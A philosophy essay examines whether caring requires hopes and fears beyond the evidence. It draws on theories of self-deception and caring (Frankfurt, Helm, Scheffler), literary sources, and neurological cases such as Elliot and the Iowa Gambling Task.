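# Whether Caring Requires Irrational Hopes and Fears

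## The argument that only an irrational being can care

Caring is a lasting concern for someone or something for its own sake. Someone who cares about a friend, a garden or a political cause can gain or lose by what happens to them. Philosophers disagree about whether caring requires some irrationality. Some hold that a person can care deeply and still judge soberly, and that sober judgement helps her look after what she cares about. Others hold that to care, people must deceive themselves into hoping and fearing more than the evidence supports. If the second view is right, a perfectly rational being could not care about anything.

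Take a parent whose child has a serious illness. Only one treatment exists, and it cures 5 of every 100 children who receive it. The doctors have explained this to her, and she has no reason to think that her child differs from the others. She agrees to the treatment, sits by the bed, and tells everyone who asks that her child is going to get well. Few people would blame her, and some would think less of a parent who kept repeating that the chance was one in twenty. The argument builds on that reaction:

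1. To care about someone or something is in part to hope and fear for it.
2. The hopes and fears that make up caring exceed the evidence, and self-deception keeps them up.
3. A fully rational agent has no hopes or fears of this kind.

Therefore no fully rational agent cares. This is the necessity claim. A further step concerns self-knowledge:

4. Agents discover their deepest longings only through irrational hopes, fears and dreams.

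Therefore a perfectly rational machine would be blind to its own deepest longings. This is the blindness claim.

This argument is reconstructed from claims that different writers made separately. No philosopher is known to have made the whole argument, and several of those writers would reject its conclusions.

The necessity claim follows only if steps 1 and 2 hold without exception. If parents in this position only usually hope for more than the evidence supports, then caring people are often irrational, which few would dispute, but an unusual parent could still care and be rational. Step 3 is close to true by definition, since an agent with irrational hopes is not fully rational.

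The blindness claim is harder to derive. A longing is a deep, lasting desire for something absent, and an agent may have one without recognising it. Step 4 mentions dreams, but step 3 rules out only certain hopes and fears, so the argument must also assume that a fully rational agent has no dreams that reveal its longings. The two conclusions are also hard to reconcile. A machine can be blind to its deepest longings only if it has some, and many of the deepest human longings come from caring. A parent longs for her child's recovery because she cares about the child. If no fully rational agent cares, a perfectly rational machine has no such longings to overlook. Anyone who defends both conclusions must therefore hold that the machine has longings that don't involve caring.

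### What a fully rational agent is like

An agent is epistemically rational when she believes in proportion to the evidence. Philosophers express the strength of a belief as a credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The parent's evidence supports a credence of 0.05 that the treatment will cure her child. An agent is instrumentally rational when she chooses what best serves her ends, given her beliefs. Agreeing to a treatment that usually fails can be instrumentally rational when nothing else works. An emotion is fitting when it represents its object correctly, as fear does when its object is dangerous. A fully rational agent is epistemically and instrumentally rational, and any emotions she has are fitting. A hope or fear is irrational when it rests on a belief that the evidence does not support, or when it does not fit its object.

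None of this requires the agent to know everything. A parent with a credence of 0.05 that her child will recover knows what the treatment has done for other children, but not whether it will work for hers. Philosophers usually define hoping for an outcome as wanting it and thinking it neither impossible nor certain. Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, adds a third condition, mental imagery of what it would be like if the outcome came about. An omniscient parent could not hope on either definition, since she would already know how the treatment ends. A fully rational parent could, because she wants the cure, gives it some chance, and may picture the journey home. Defending step 2 therefore requires showing that this sort of hope, held when the chance is one in twenty, is not enough for caring, and the fact that omniscience rules out hope does not show that.

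A fully rational person can still have feelings. A child who will probably not recover is in danger, and a parent who fears for that child has understood the situation. The definition also allows for a parent without emotions, who would stay as calm as Spock of *Star Trek*, the best-known example of the stock rational character in film and television. But it gives no reason to rank that parent's calm above the other's fear.

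### Self-deception and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception* (2006) starts from a minimal account, in which a person moved by some desire or emotion seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. The parent might say that her child will get well, yet keep putting off booking the summer holiday.

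A definition of self-deception that requires a false belief may not cover her case. Five children in a hundred get well, and if hers is one of them, her belief was true all along, even though she held it for bad reasons. The argument needs a slightly wider definition, on which people deceive themselves when they form or keep a belief against the evidence because they are motivated to, whether or not it turns out to be true.

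A parent who says that her child will recover need not be deceiving herself even in this wider sense. She may have misheard the doctor and think that the treatment *fails* in 5 cases of 100. This is an ordinary error that no wish produced, and she would correct it as soon as someone repeated the figure. Or she may never have asked for the figure and, because she so badly wants the treatment to work, assumed that it does. This is nearer to wishful thinking, and philosophers dispute where wishful thinking ends and self-deception begins. Those who think that people deceive themselves on purpose say that the purpose distinguishes the two. Others say that the self-deceiver recognises evidence against her belief, or at least has more of it than the wishful thinker has. By the evidence test, a parent deceives herself if she hears the figure of 5 in 100 and then decides, without any evidence, that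 it must come from older and weaker children.

She may also be imagining the recovery, which doesn't commit her to any belief about its chances. She can picture it in detail, and even talk for the child's sake as though it were certain, while her credence stays at 0.05.

Self-deception is itself hard to explain. On the traditional model, the parent deceives herself the way a liar deceives someone else, by intentionally causing a belief she knows is false. She would then have to believe both that her child will recover and that it will not, and carry out a plan that works only if she doesn't notice it. Some defenders of the model divide the mind into parts. Others spread the deception over time, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case of an official who destroys the records of her wrongdoing, forgets doing so, and a year later sincerely concludes from the doctored files that she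 is innocent.

The philosopher Alfred Mele does not require the plan. On his account, it is enough, roughly, that a person's motives bias how she treats the data, that this bias leads her to a false belief, and that her data better support the opposite belief. He later added the conditions that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is wrong, and that she reaches the belief through critical reasoning she wrongly takes to be sound. Step 2 needs nothing stronger than this. The standard example is Allison, who believes, against most of her evidence, that her daughter has no learning difficulties. She misreads the signs because she wants this to be true or fears that it isn't.

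Allison is a parent who cares, so the argument should apply to her, but her case exposes a weakness in step 2. According to that step, self-deception sustains both the hopes and the fears that make up caring. Allison's self-deception sustains her comforting belief and *quells* her fear. A parent who deceived herself completely about the treatment would have nothing left to fear. Self-deception could sustain fear only by supporting the unwelcome belief instead, as when a jealous husband convinces himself of the betrayal he dreads.

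Some philosophers deny that the self-deceiver believes the comforting claim. They describe her state as pretence, imagination, or even hope. If they are right, the parent at the bedside may hold no belief that goes beyond the evidence, and step 2 relies on her holding one. She could still be at fault for letting a pretence guide decisions that her real estimate should guide, but that is a different failing from holding an irrational belief.

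Self-deception is also a problem for step 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it may make us strangers to ourselves. An agent whose hopes rest on self-deception would seem badly placed to learn what she longs for, but according to step 4, such hopes are part of her only way of learning it.

### Literary and philosophical ancestors

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novella *Notes from Underground* (1864), the unnamed narrator, usually called the Underground Man, attacks thinkers who expect science to make people reasonable. They believe that people act badly only because they mistake their own interests, and that once science has worked out those interests and tabulated every human action, people will do what is good for them. He answers that people have always knowingly acted against their own interests. The usual lists of human advantages (prosperity, wealth, freedom, peace) leave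 out the one people prize most, which is to choose for oneself, however foolishly. He reckons that reason satisfies about a twentieth of his capacity for life. If someone found the formula for all our desires, he argues, we would stop desiring, because no one would want to choose by rule. Even a man given every comfort would insist on keeping his "fantastic dreams", and would go mad on purpose if all else failed, to prove that he is not a piano key.

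The Underground Man's speech anticipates the necessity claim only in part. It is about wanting and choosing, not about caring for anyone, and the rationality it rejects is mostly instrumental. It doesn't depend on beliefs that exceed the evidence. The Underground Man himself considers free choice the greatest advantage, as he has his imagined critics point out. Someone who values independence above everything may therefore be acting rationally when he does something foolish to keep it. The Underground Man also equates being predictable with being rational, though an observer with the right formula could predict a thoroughly irrational man. In step 4 of the argument, irrational dreams reveal the unknown desire, whereas the Underground Man is glad that desire still depends on something we don't know.

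The Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno, in *Tragic Sense Of Life* (originally *Del sentimiento trágico de la vida*), comes much nearer to this argument. He starts from the longing never to die, which he thinks underlies all philosophy, whether or not philosophers notice it. He traces love to the same longing, since whoever loves another wishes to live on in that person. Reason, he thinks, shows that individual consciousness ends with the body. Neither the longing nor the proof yields to the other, and he rejects every compromise between them. For him, believing in immortality means wishing for it so strongly that the wish overrides reason. He calls the purely rational man an aberration who will never know ethics or succeed in defining happiness, because happiness is something people live and feel.

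Unamuno also discusses an ill child. In Mark's Gospel, a father brings his tormented son to Jesus for a cure, and cries out that he believes and needs help with his unbelief. For Unamuno, this contradiction gives the cry its human value. The father believes because he needs his son cured, and he knows that he doubts. His hope goes beyond the evidence, as step 2 requires, but he keeps it without deceiving himself, since he acknowledges both his wish and his doubt.

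Another argument in the same book is that complete certainty of either annihilation or survival would make life impossible for us. This is easy to confuse with an attack on rationality, but it does not apply to a fully rational agent whose credence in survival is between 0 and 1, because she is not certain of either outcome.

On the blindness claim, Unamuno writes that a voice murmurs "Who knows!" in a secret chamber of the convinced unbeliever's spirit, though the man may not think he hears it. A rational person would then have a doubt, and behind it a longing, that he does not recognise as his own. It is hard to see what could count against this, because Unamuno does not believe people who say they have never heard the voice, except for a few whom he considers stupid in matters of feeling.

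### Who holds the steps today

Kyle Eschenroeder makes a similar but more cheerful argument for a popular audience in *Caring and Reality*, an essay for the blog Ribbonfarm. He argues that an accurate view of the world is not always the best one to aim for. In a stressful situation, he says, irrational optimism may help more than rational pessimism, and people who care attend to the thing they care about rather than the odds. This description fits the parent at the bedside, but he never says that a rational agent cannot care. He first criticizes the dream of omniscience, using Tolkien's all-seeing crystal ball, and then moves on to measurement and logic as though perfect knowledge and perfect reasoning were the same thing. His best example is evidence against step 2. An ambitious mother who pushes her daughter towards Harvard comes to care better because she lets go of her dream for the girl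 and sees the girl's own needs more accurately.

*Anticipation vs Faith at What Cost Rationality*, a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well, contains further parts of this argument. One contributor asks what people would do if true rationality required them to give up something even more basic to human life than faith. Another compares falling in love to religious conviction, because it persists without supporting evidence and despite argument. The discussion also includes a thought experiment in which a neurosurgeon offers to turn you into a perfect Bayesian, an agent who revises every degree of belief exactly as probability theory prescribes, but you would lose conscious experience. Someone also mentions that people can feel certain a critically ill relative will recover, and that this feeling is real even when they are wrong.

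The last example fairly describes the feeling that step 2 refers to, but it doesn't show that everyone who cares must have it. The surgeon's patient loses consciousness because the story stipulates it, and nothing about good reasoning explains the loss. Love can lack support from evidence without going against it. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, makes a similar point about choosing between an apple and an orange. No numerical formula settles the choice, but people make it easily, with the help of brain structures that respond to signs of a desirable or undesirable outcome. A preference for oranges has no rational basis in this sense, but nobody would call it irrational.

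Academic philosophers have defended more careful claims close to steps 1 and 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hope* (2017), almost all major philosophers grant hope an important role in motivation, religious belief or politics. That falls short of step 1, since hope can move people to act without being part of what caring is. Catherine Rioux's *Interpersonal hope and loving attention* ties hope more closely to love by arguing that friendship itself gives us special reasons to hope that the people we love will succeed in their difficult goals. Rioux asks whether supporting them requires us to ignore some of our evidence, but she holds that hope has its own norms of epistemic rationality, so it could be both loving and rational.

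*Five Theses About Caring* opposes step 1. It defends the view that caring is not an emotion, that belief and desire do not add up to it, and that some animals are capable of it. If caring is a state of its own kind, the parent's hope and fear when her child falls ill may be effects of her caring rather than necessary parts of it. The necessity claim might then be false, because a parent could still care while hoping and fearing exactly as much as the evidence allows.

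## What it is to care about something

Whether the parent's hope and fear are parts of her caring or effects of it depends on what caring is. Some philosophers locate caring in the will and others in a pattern of emotions. Others add a judgement that the thing is worth caring about. These theories differ greatly in how well they support step 1 of the argument, that to care is in part to hope and fear.

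Three people are hard to classify as caring or not caring. A severely depressed parent feels nothing about her sick child, or about anything else, but still gets up every night to give the child medicine. A nurse gives the same child the same medicine because it is her job. A sports fan shouts and sweats through a match but has forgotten the result by the weekend. Most people would say that the parent cares and that the nurse may not, and would hesitate over the fan.

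### Caring as a commitment of the will

Harry Frankfurt (1998), in *Some Thoughts About Caring*, was dissatisfied with philosophers explaining action mainly by what people desire. People want many things that they don't care about. Frankfurt's *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005) gives the example of an idle wish to flick away a crumb. Someone may act on this wish willingly, but she wouldn't mind if it vanished. When she cares about something, she wants to go on wanting it, at least until she has it. She counts it as a lapse if she neglects the desire, and she tries to revive it if it fades. Caring is therefore a commitment to a desire and, unlike a desire, it can't be momentary. As Rousse (2016) points out in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, Frankfurt thinks that a person who cares must regard herself as having a future.

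A person can commit herself to a desire only if she can step back from it. Frankfurt imagines a father who loves his son and suddenly finds in himself a desire to kill him, which revolts him. In Frankfurt's view, the father must decide whether to accept the desire as his own, but the desire doesn't give him even a weak reason to act on it. He rejects it. Frankfurt thinks animals and small children cannot accept or reject their desires in this way.

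For Frankfurt, love is a form of caring. The lover is concerned for the good of what he loves for its own sake, accepts no substitute for it, and gains or loses as it does. He also cannot help loving it. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a mother decides that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the moment comes she finds that she can't do it, though nobody is stopping her. Frankfurt calls this a *volitional necessity*, a limit on what a person can will that comes from her own will. An addict may be just as unable to give up a drug, but his craving overpowers him against his will, whereas someone who loves wholeheartedly fully supports the force that constrains her. Love involves two such necessities, because the lover cannot help loving and cannot help treating the good of what he loves as a powerful reason to act.

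Frankfurt adds that love creates these reasons and does not itself depend on any. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and this love does not usually come from noticing how valuable the children are. He supports this with an argument about importance. A thing is important only if it makes a difference, and since some differences are trivial, it must make an *important* difference. We then have to ask what makes that difference important, and each answer raises the same question. Frankfurt thinks this stops only at something a person already cares about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health.

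Moran (2007) objects to this argument in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*. He replies that every inquiry has to start from some beliefs and standards, and that this is harmless as long as the inquiry can later correct them. He also points out that people give reasons for caring about their work or their families. They describe what they find in that work or family, without claiming to prove that anyone else must care too. Rousse objects that Frankfurt treats our deepest commitments as natural facts that nobody could be asked to justify, and sides with the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that any commitment can come into question. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* rejects Frankfurt's claim that our choices would be arbitrary without fixed limits on what we can care about.

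This dispute matters less to the necessity claim than one might expect. If Frankfurt is right, the parent's love does not rest on evidence, so it cannot go beyond the evidence. Even if she can give reasons for her love, as Moran holds, those reasons may be good ones. Frankfurt also thinks that love can go wrong when its object is not what the lover took it to be, so a lover has reason to want accurate beliefs.

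Frankfurt rejects step 1 as most readers would understand it. He writes that love need not come with any particular feelings or thoughts. It usually stirs up strong feelings because so much is at stake for the lover, but those feelings are not part of what love is. The lover cannot avoid being open to loss, which is different from being afraid. Lopez-Cantero (2022), in *Non-harmonious love*, illustrates Frankfurt's view with the example of Manuela, whose partner John loses his job. Apart from any sadness she feels for him, her own life now goes worse because his does.

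A weaker version of step 1 still holds. If a parent is committed to wanting her child to recover, and correctly estimates the chance of recovery at one in twenty, she meets the usual definition of hope whatever she feels, and she is no more hopeful than the evidence warrants.

### Caring as a pattern of emotions

People can commit themselves to something they do not yet care about. Bennett Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, describes Martin, an executive absorbed in his work, who realises that his children are growing up without him and that he feels no great loss. He resolves to come to care about their interests, but his daughter's soccer games still bore him, and he has to force himself to go. Helm concludes that willing and caring are different.

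He also rejects Frankfurt's view that caring requires settled self-approval. A father whose child has rejected him may still care about the child while wishing he cared less. A 1950s housewife may take great pride in keeping house well without ever having asked herself whether she wanted to do it.

Helm's alternative is that to care about something is to respond to its fortunes with a consistent pattern of emotions and desires. A person who cares about a goal wants it, fears for it when something threatens it, hopes when it seems within reach, and is angry with those who get in the way. To explain what unites these emotions, Helm distinguishes three elements in each of them. Lopez-Cantero sets them out using his example of a gardener who is angry that rabbits are eating his tomatoes:

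- The *target* is what the emotion is directed at, in this case the rabbits.
- The *formal object* is the evaluation that makes the emotion the kind it is. Anger evaluates its target as offensive, and fear evaluates its target as dangerous.
- The *focus* is the thing the person cares about, which makes sense of the evaluation. Here it is the tomatoes. If the gardener did not care about them, the rabbits would not offend him.

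When the parent fears her child's illness, the illness is the target, danger is the formal object, and the child is the focus.

An emotion commits the person who has it to the importance of its focus, and so to other emotions with the same focus. "Commits" here means that the person ought to feel these other emotions, given what they already feel, and is not a prediction that they will. The gardener who is angry with the rabbits ought also to worry about frost and to be pleased when the tomatoes ripen. These commitments extend over time. If Martin succeeds in changing, he will hope before a game that his daughter's team can pull off an upset, and during it he will fear a late rally by the other side. Afterwards he will be happy if she has won and sad if she has lost. If he felt nothing either way, there would be reason to doubt that he had been hoping for her sake. The parent who hopes that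 the treatment works likewise commits herself to relief if it does and to disappointment, or something far worse, if it does not.

This account looks circular, because emotions respond to what a person already cares about, and caring consists largely of emotions. Helm accepts that each depends on the other. No single emotion has to come first, since a person cares when enough of her emotions and desires form a coherent pattern, including those she would have if things went differently. The pattern can survive some conflict, as in the case of the rejected father, but with too much conflict it no longer makes sense to say that the person cares.

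Other philosophers have given similar accounts of caring. David Shoemaker, in *Caring, Identification, and Agency* (2003), holds that when we say someone cares about a thing, we are referring to the emotions she is prone to feel as it fares well or badly. Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Caring and Internality* (2007), defends a related view in order to include people whom Frankfurt's account leaves out. A small child who tries to comfort a crying parent seems to care about that parent, years before the child can examine its own desires. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things after losing the ability to plan their lives or remember them as a whole.

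Helm goes further and includes dogs and cats, which care about things but cannot care about what they care about. *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?* (2014), an essay for Big Questions Online, also includes them, but excludes missiles and computers because they have goals without emotions. On this view, how well a computer reasons has no bearing on whether it cares.

The emotional theories support most of step 1, with one correction. Suppose the treatment works and the child recovers. The parent has nothing left to hope or fear about this illness, but she still cares about the child. Step 1 should therefore be that to care is in part to be *disposed* to hope and fear when the loved person's fortunes are uncertain.

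### Judging that something is worth it

An account of caring as a pattern of emotions might seem to leave out what the carer believes about the thing she cares about. In *Valuing and Caring* (2009), Jeffrey Seidman accepts the emotional dispositions that Jaworska describes and adds a disposition to believe that the thing one cares about gives one reasons for action and emotion. Samuel Scheffler requires more in *Valuing*, where he holds that to value something is to believe that it is valuable, to be open to a range of emotions about it, to see those emotions as deserved, and to treat facts about it as reasons for action. Niko Kolodny applies a similar idea to love in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003). On his view, a mother who loves her daughter believes, among other things, that being her mother is a reason to help her and to be moved by what happens to her.

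Philosophers who think love answers to reasons can explain what is wrong when a father is indifferent to his own child. On Kolodny's view, the father has a reason to love the child and is failing to respond to it. This case is awkward for Frankfurt, because if love answers to no reasons at all, it is hard to say what is wrong beyond the fact that most fathers are not indifferent.

Small children and animals are the hardest cases for this view. A toddler can be upset by his mother's tears without believing that she is valuable or that his distress is merited. *Five Theses About Caring* adds to the difficulty by holding both that to care is to value and that some animals care. If both are true, valuing cannot require the beliefs that Scheffler describes. Helm identifies caring with a pattern of many emotions, so he could agree with the paper that caring is not an emotion, but not that it is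 a state of its own kind.

If caring includes a belief, that belief can be false or unsupported, which gives some initial support to step 2 (that the hopes and fears in caring exceed the evidence). For example, a man wrongly told that a stranger is his long-lost daughter may come to love her because of that mistake. But the belief that Scheffler and Kolodny require is about the worth of the child or the relationship, and it implies nothing about the child's chances of recovery. A parent can believe that her child is worth every effort and that the treatment will probably fail.

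### The depressed parent and the dutiful nurse

Frankfurt's theory seems to fit the depressed parent well. She feels neither hope nor fear, but when the child cries she cannot help treating the cry as a reason to get up. If she also sets two alarms in case she sleeps through one, she is protecting her commitment as he describes. But depression can weaken the will as well as the feelings. Frankfurt himself describes severely depressed people as lacking the momentum that carries others from one moment to the next. If the parent got up only out of habit, he would have much less reason to say that she cares.

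Helm thinks it makes no sense to say that someone cares if she would not respond emotionally *no matter what*. She can meet this condition while ill, because it covers what she would feel if she were well. Her illness may be blocking her emotions, as a heavy sedative might, in which case she cares partly in virtue of hopes and fears that she is not having. But if nothing, not even recovery, would bring the emotions back, Helm would have to put her in the same position as Martin on the day of his resolution, as someone who wants to care and acts accordingly. That seems wrong about a person who drags herself out of bed every night for her child, and it is a strong reason to prefer Frankfurt's theory here. People who have lost some of their feelings through brain damage are real cases to compare with this one.

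Seidman could say that the parent has kept part of caring, since she still believes that her child's needs give her reasons. On Scheffler's account, she may even believe that fear would be the right response to the illness and know that she cannot feel it. None of these verdicts supports step 2, because this parent gets up without any inflated hope.

The nurse does exactly what the parent does, so behaviour alone does not determine who cares. Helm points out that people can force themselves to act because someone told them to. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an extreme case, many participants gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks to another person because the experimenter instructed them to, although doing so plainly disturbed them. The nurse also judges the child's health to be valuable, but that is not enough for caring either. Moran reports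 that Frankfurt thinks we can be certain of a thing's value and still give it no importance in our lives.

The nurse and the parent differ in the object of their concern. If the hospital moved the nurse to another ward, she could direct the same concern at another patient, and she might never ask what became of this one. The parent would accept no substitute. On Helm's view, we should ask what the nurse would feel if the child died. If she would feel only relief that her records were in order, the focus of her emotions is her own performance. She may care a great deal about doing her job properly, or about patients in general, without caring about this child.

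She could come to care, however. Helm recommends something like Blaise Pascal's advice that people who want to believe in God should behave as believers do until belief follows. Martin goes to the games, pays attention, and imitates the cheering of a devoted father. At first he cheers because he thinks he ought to. If he succeeds, that motive drops away and he cheers because his daughter has scored. Helm admits that this may not work. When it does, Martin genuinely cares, and he has not deceived himself, because he knew all along that he was forcing his enthusiasm.

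### The sports fan

In *Who cares about winning?*, Nathaniel Baron-Schmitt raises a puzzle about people who seem to care intensely about an outcome they know doesn't matter. Ginger sweats when Milo attacks her king in a chess game with nothing at stake, but a few hours later neither of them remembers who won. Daniel watches the Dallas Cowboys from the edge of his seat, but spends no time lamenting a defeat the next day. If this is caring, a great deal of ordinary caring looks irrational.

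He rejects several explanations. Winning might matter as an achievement, but Daniel achieves nothing by watching television, and people get just as excited about bingo, which takes no skill. Ginger might care because caring makes the game more fun, but that is only a reason to *make* herself care. Similarly, if a billionaire promised you a fortune for coming to care whether the number of blades of grass on your lawn is prime, it might be sensible to take a pill that made you care, but you would still have no reason to care about the number itself. Frankfurt's theory doesn't fit either, because it requires caring to last, and Ginger's interest can disappear if she glances at the news on her phone.

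Baron-Schmitt concludes that Ginger and Daniel do not care about winning. They "quasi-care", meaning they have the feelings and bodily reactions that usually go with caring. He adapts an idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton's work on fiction. Someone who vividly imagines being trapped in a dark cave may sweat and feel something like claustrophobia without believing he is trapped. Similarly, Ginger imagines that it is important to checkmate Milo. Imagining this produces the feelings, which she then imagines are real caring.

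Make-believe of this kind is not irrational. Ginger has no false belief about the game, and she has a good reason to imagine that winning matters, because it makes playing more fun. If Milo said that the result didn't matter, he would spoil her fun, but he would not be correcting a mistake. If she had deceived herself about the game, she would have a belief to defend against him. Baron-Schmitt holds that irrationality begins when people come to believe what they had been imagining, as he thinks fans who riot after a match do.

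He also compares the feelings themselves to a headache, which nobody can have for good or bad reasons. This comparison is less convincing, because Daniel's excitement rises as the Cowboys approach the goal line and drops when they lose the ball, while a headache would not follow the game so closely. But if his feelings can be assessed as responses to the game, they may well be appropriate, since he is excited when excitement fits the make-believe.

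Nils-Hennes Stear objects that people often care briefly but sincerely. For example, they are shaken by news of a distant famine and hardly think of it the next day. Baron-Schmitt answers that these people would be concerned again if someone raised the subject, whereas Ginger would shrug if someone mentioned her defeat. He also offers a moral test. If a friend has spent years on an epic poem and you find the only copy, you have a reason to keep it safe even if you think little of the poem, but Milo has no reason to let Ginger win.

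Other fans really do care. Lopez-Cantero describes Aby, who has supported Manchester United for years and considers the club part of what makes her life worth living. Her partner Adam is happy when the team wins, although the club means nothing to him. On Helm's theory, the focus of Adam's happiness is Aby, and he is happy about the wins only because she values the club. Aby's caring lasts, and a defeat is a loss to her. She need not believe that the result matters to non-supporters, and she can hope for a win while agreeing with the bookmakers that it is unlikely.

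If Baron-Schmitt is right about Daniel, someone can have feelings much like hope and fear without caring, and if Frankfurt is right about the depressed parent, someone can also care without having such feelings.

### Standards for the emotions in caring

Helm's theory is the most favourable to step 1 and the least favourable to step 2, because it holds that the emotions that make up caring are subject to rational standards. A person who cares about something ought to respond emotionally when, and only when, it is threatened or helped. Helm therefore rejects the idea that reason and emotion are opposed, and describes the rationality of persons as essentially emotional. On this view, a parent who loves her child but feels no fear when the child is in danger is not fully rational.

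A defender of step 2 might appeal to a distinction Helm draws in a note. An emotion can be *normal*, in his sense, because it responds to something the person really cares about, yet inappropriate because she lacks sufficient grounds for the evaluation it contains. A parent who panics at every harmless rash has irrational fears of this kind. They are part of her caring because their focus is the child, but her well-founded fear of the serious illness has the same focus. If she stopped panicking about rashes, the pattern would remain, and it would be in danger only if she stopped fearing the illness too.

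But a coherent pattern of emotions can be based on a wrong estimate. A parent convinced that her child will recover can have hopes, plans and later disappointments that fit together perfectly, even though the real chance of recovery is one in twenty. Helm's theory allows for this kind of caring, but a parent whose hopes and fears match the real odds has an equally coherent pattern of emotions.

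## What becomes of caring when feeling is lost

The depressed parent who gets up for her child without feeling anything is an invented case, but neurologists have described real people who lost feeling or drive through brain damage and kept most of their intelligence. If those people also stopped caring, that would support step 1, because caring would seem to depend on a capacity for hope and fear. It would not support step 2 in the same way, because step 2 is about hopes and fears that go beyond the evidence, and a patient who loses all feeling loses well-founded hopes and fears too.

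### Elliot

The best-known case is patient EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985 and whom Damasio later called Elliot in his book *Descartes' Error*. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), he was prudent and responsible until age 35, when surgeons removed a tumour from his brain. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the frontal lobes near the midline.

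Elliot had been a successful accountant, happily married with two children, and a leader in his community. *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, which compares autistic people with neurological patients, reports that after the operation he went through two divorces in two years, drifted from job to job, and went bankrupt in a risky venture with someone of doubtful reputation. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. Yet his IQ was over 130, according to *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, and he did well on tests such as verbal fluency, in which people produce as many words of a given kind as they can. The same paper suggests that this gap between test results and daily life may arise because tests have clear rules that much of ordinary life lacks.

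It is less clear whether Elliot still cared about other people. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* groups him with Phineas Gage, who survived an iron bar through the skull in 1848 and afterwards seemed unconcerned about other people's feelings or his commitments to them. On this reading, both men lost their regard for others. But Elliot's marriage could have ended either because he no longer cared about his wife or because he still did but couldn't make the small daily decisions that looking after someone requires.

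Not every such injury has these effects. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a patient with a wound very like Gage's. Researchers tested him over eight years and did not find the expected changes in his emotions or social life. Only one side of his brain was damaged, which may have allowed the rest to compensate.

### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio explained cases like Elliot's with the *somatic marker hypothesis*, which holds that people decide partly by using signals from their own bodies. *Sensitivity towards Fear of Electric Shock in Passive Threat Situations* illustrates it with someone who burns herself on a hot stove. The pain puts her body in an unpleasant state, which she comes to associate with the circumstances. When she is next in similar circumstances, the association returns as a signal, called a somatic marker, that warns her off. Negative markers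 work as alarms and positive ones as incentives, so some options put her off and others attract her before she has reasoned about them.

These signals matter most when nobody can know in advance how a choice will turn out, as *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders* explains. Elliot could presumably have listed the risks of his business venture, but on Damasio's hypothesis, he lacked the unease that would have made another accountant hesitate to sign.

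To test the hypothesis, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose one card at a time from four decks without knowing how the decks differ. Every card wins money, and some cards also cost money. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* describes the original payoffs, which work out as follows:

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
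|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B are tempting because each card pays twice as much as a card from C or D, but anyone who keeps choosing them loses money. Counting the losing cards doesn't show which decks to avoid, since B has as few as D.

In the experiments that Bechara and colleagues published from 1994 onwards, healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage went on preferring A and B. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats even slightly. Healthy players developed skin responses before they picked a card, and the patients had none, according to Xu and Huang (2020) in *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity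 Decision*. Damasio, quoted in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, took the responses as a sign that healthy brains were "gradually learning to predict a bad outcome". In a 1997 experiment, the responses seemed to begin before the players could say which decks were bad.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged that last point in 2004. They found that players know more about the decks than Bechara and colleagues had thought, so players may choose well simply because they have worked out which decks pay. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* collects this objection and several others, drawing partly on a 2006 review by Barnaby Dunn and colleagues. It is unclear whether the emotion comes before or after the choice, other explanations fit the same data, and healthy players differ a good deal in how they play. Defenders reply that other kinds of evidence support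 the hypothesis. They add that the critics seem to assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning, and that the hypothesis requires neither.

The evidence from sweating has not become much stronger since. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory skin responses and success in the game, so differences in skin response account for about 5 per cent of the variation in how well people play. In an experiment by Fernie and Tunney, players reported what they knew after every ten cards. They played well, and most showed some knowledge of the decks from about the twentieth card, but their skin responses never distinguished good decks from bad ones. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) used a task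 in which the odds changed over time. Its several tests also failed to support the hypothesis, though the paper does not conclude that the hypothesis is wrong.

There is therefore weak evidence that bodily signals guide people towards good choices before they understand why those choices are good. The evidence is stronger that ventromedial damage can ruin people's decisions while leaving their intelligence intact, whatever the mechanism. Even if Damasio were right in every detail, his hypothesis is about how people choose, which is separate from whether they care. Someone can play cards well without caring about anyone, and people who care about a child can still make terrible decisions for the child.

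### Patients who start almost nothing

Damage deeper in the brain affects concern more directly. In 1981 the neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who had almost stopped doing anything of their own accord. The condition, called *auto-activation deficit* or *athymhormia*, follows damage to the basal ganglia, which help turn motives into action. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) defines it as a condition in which patients no longer start actions, thoughts or feelings by themselves, but respond normally to outside prompts. They typically say that their minds are empty the rest of the time. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three such patients whose intellectual capacities were normal.

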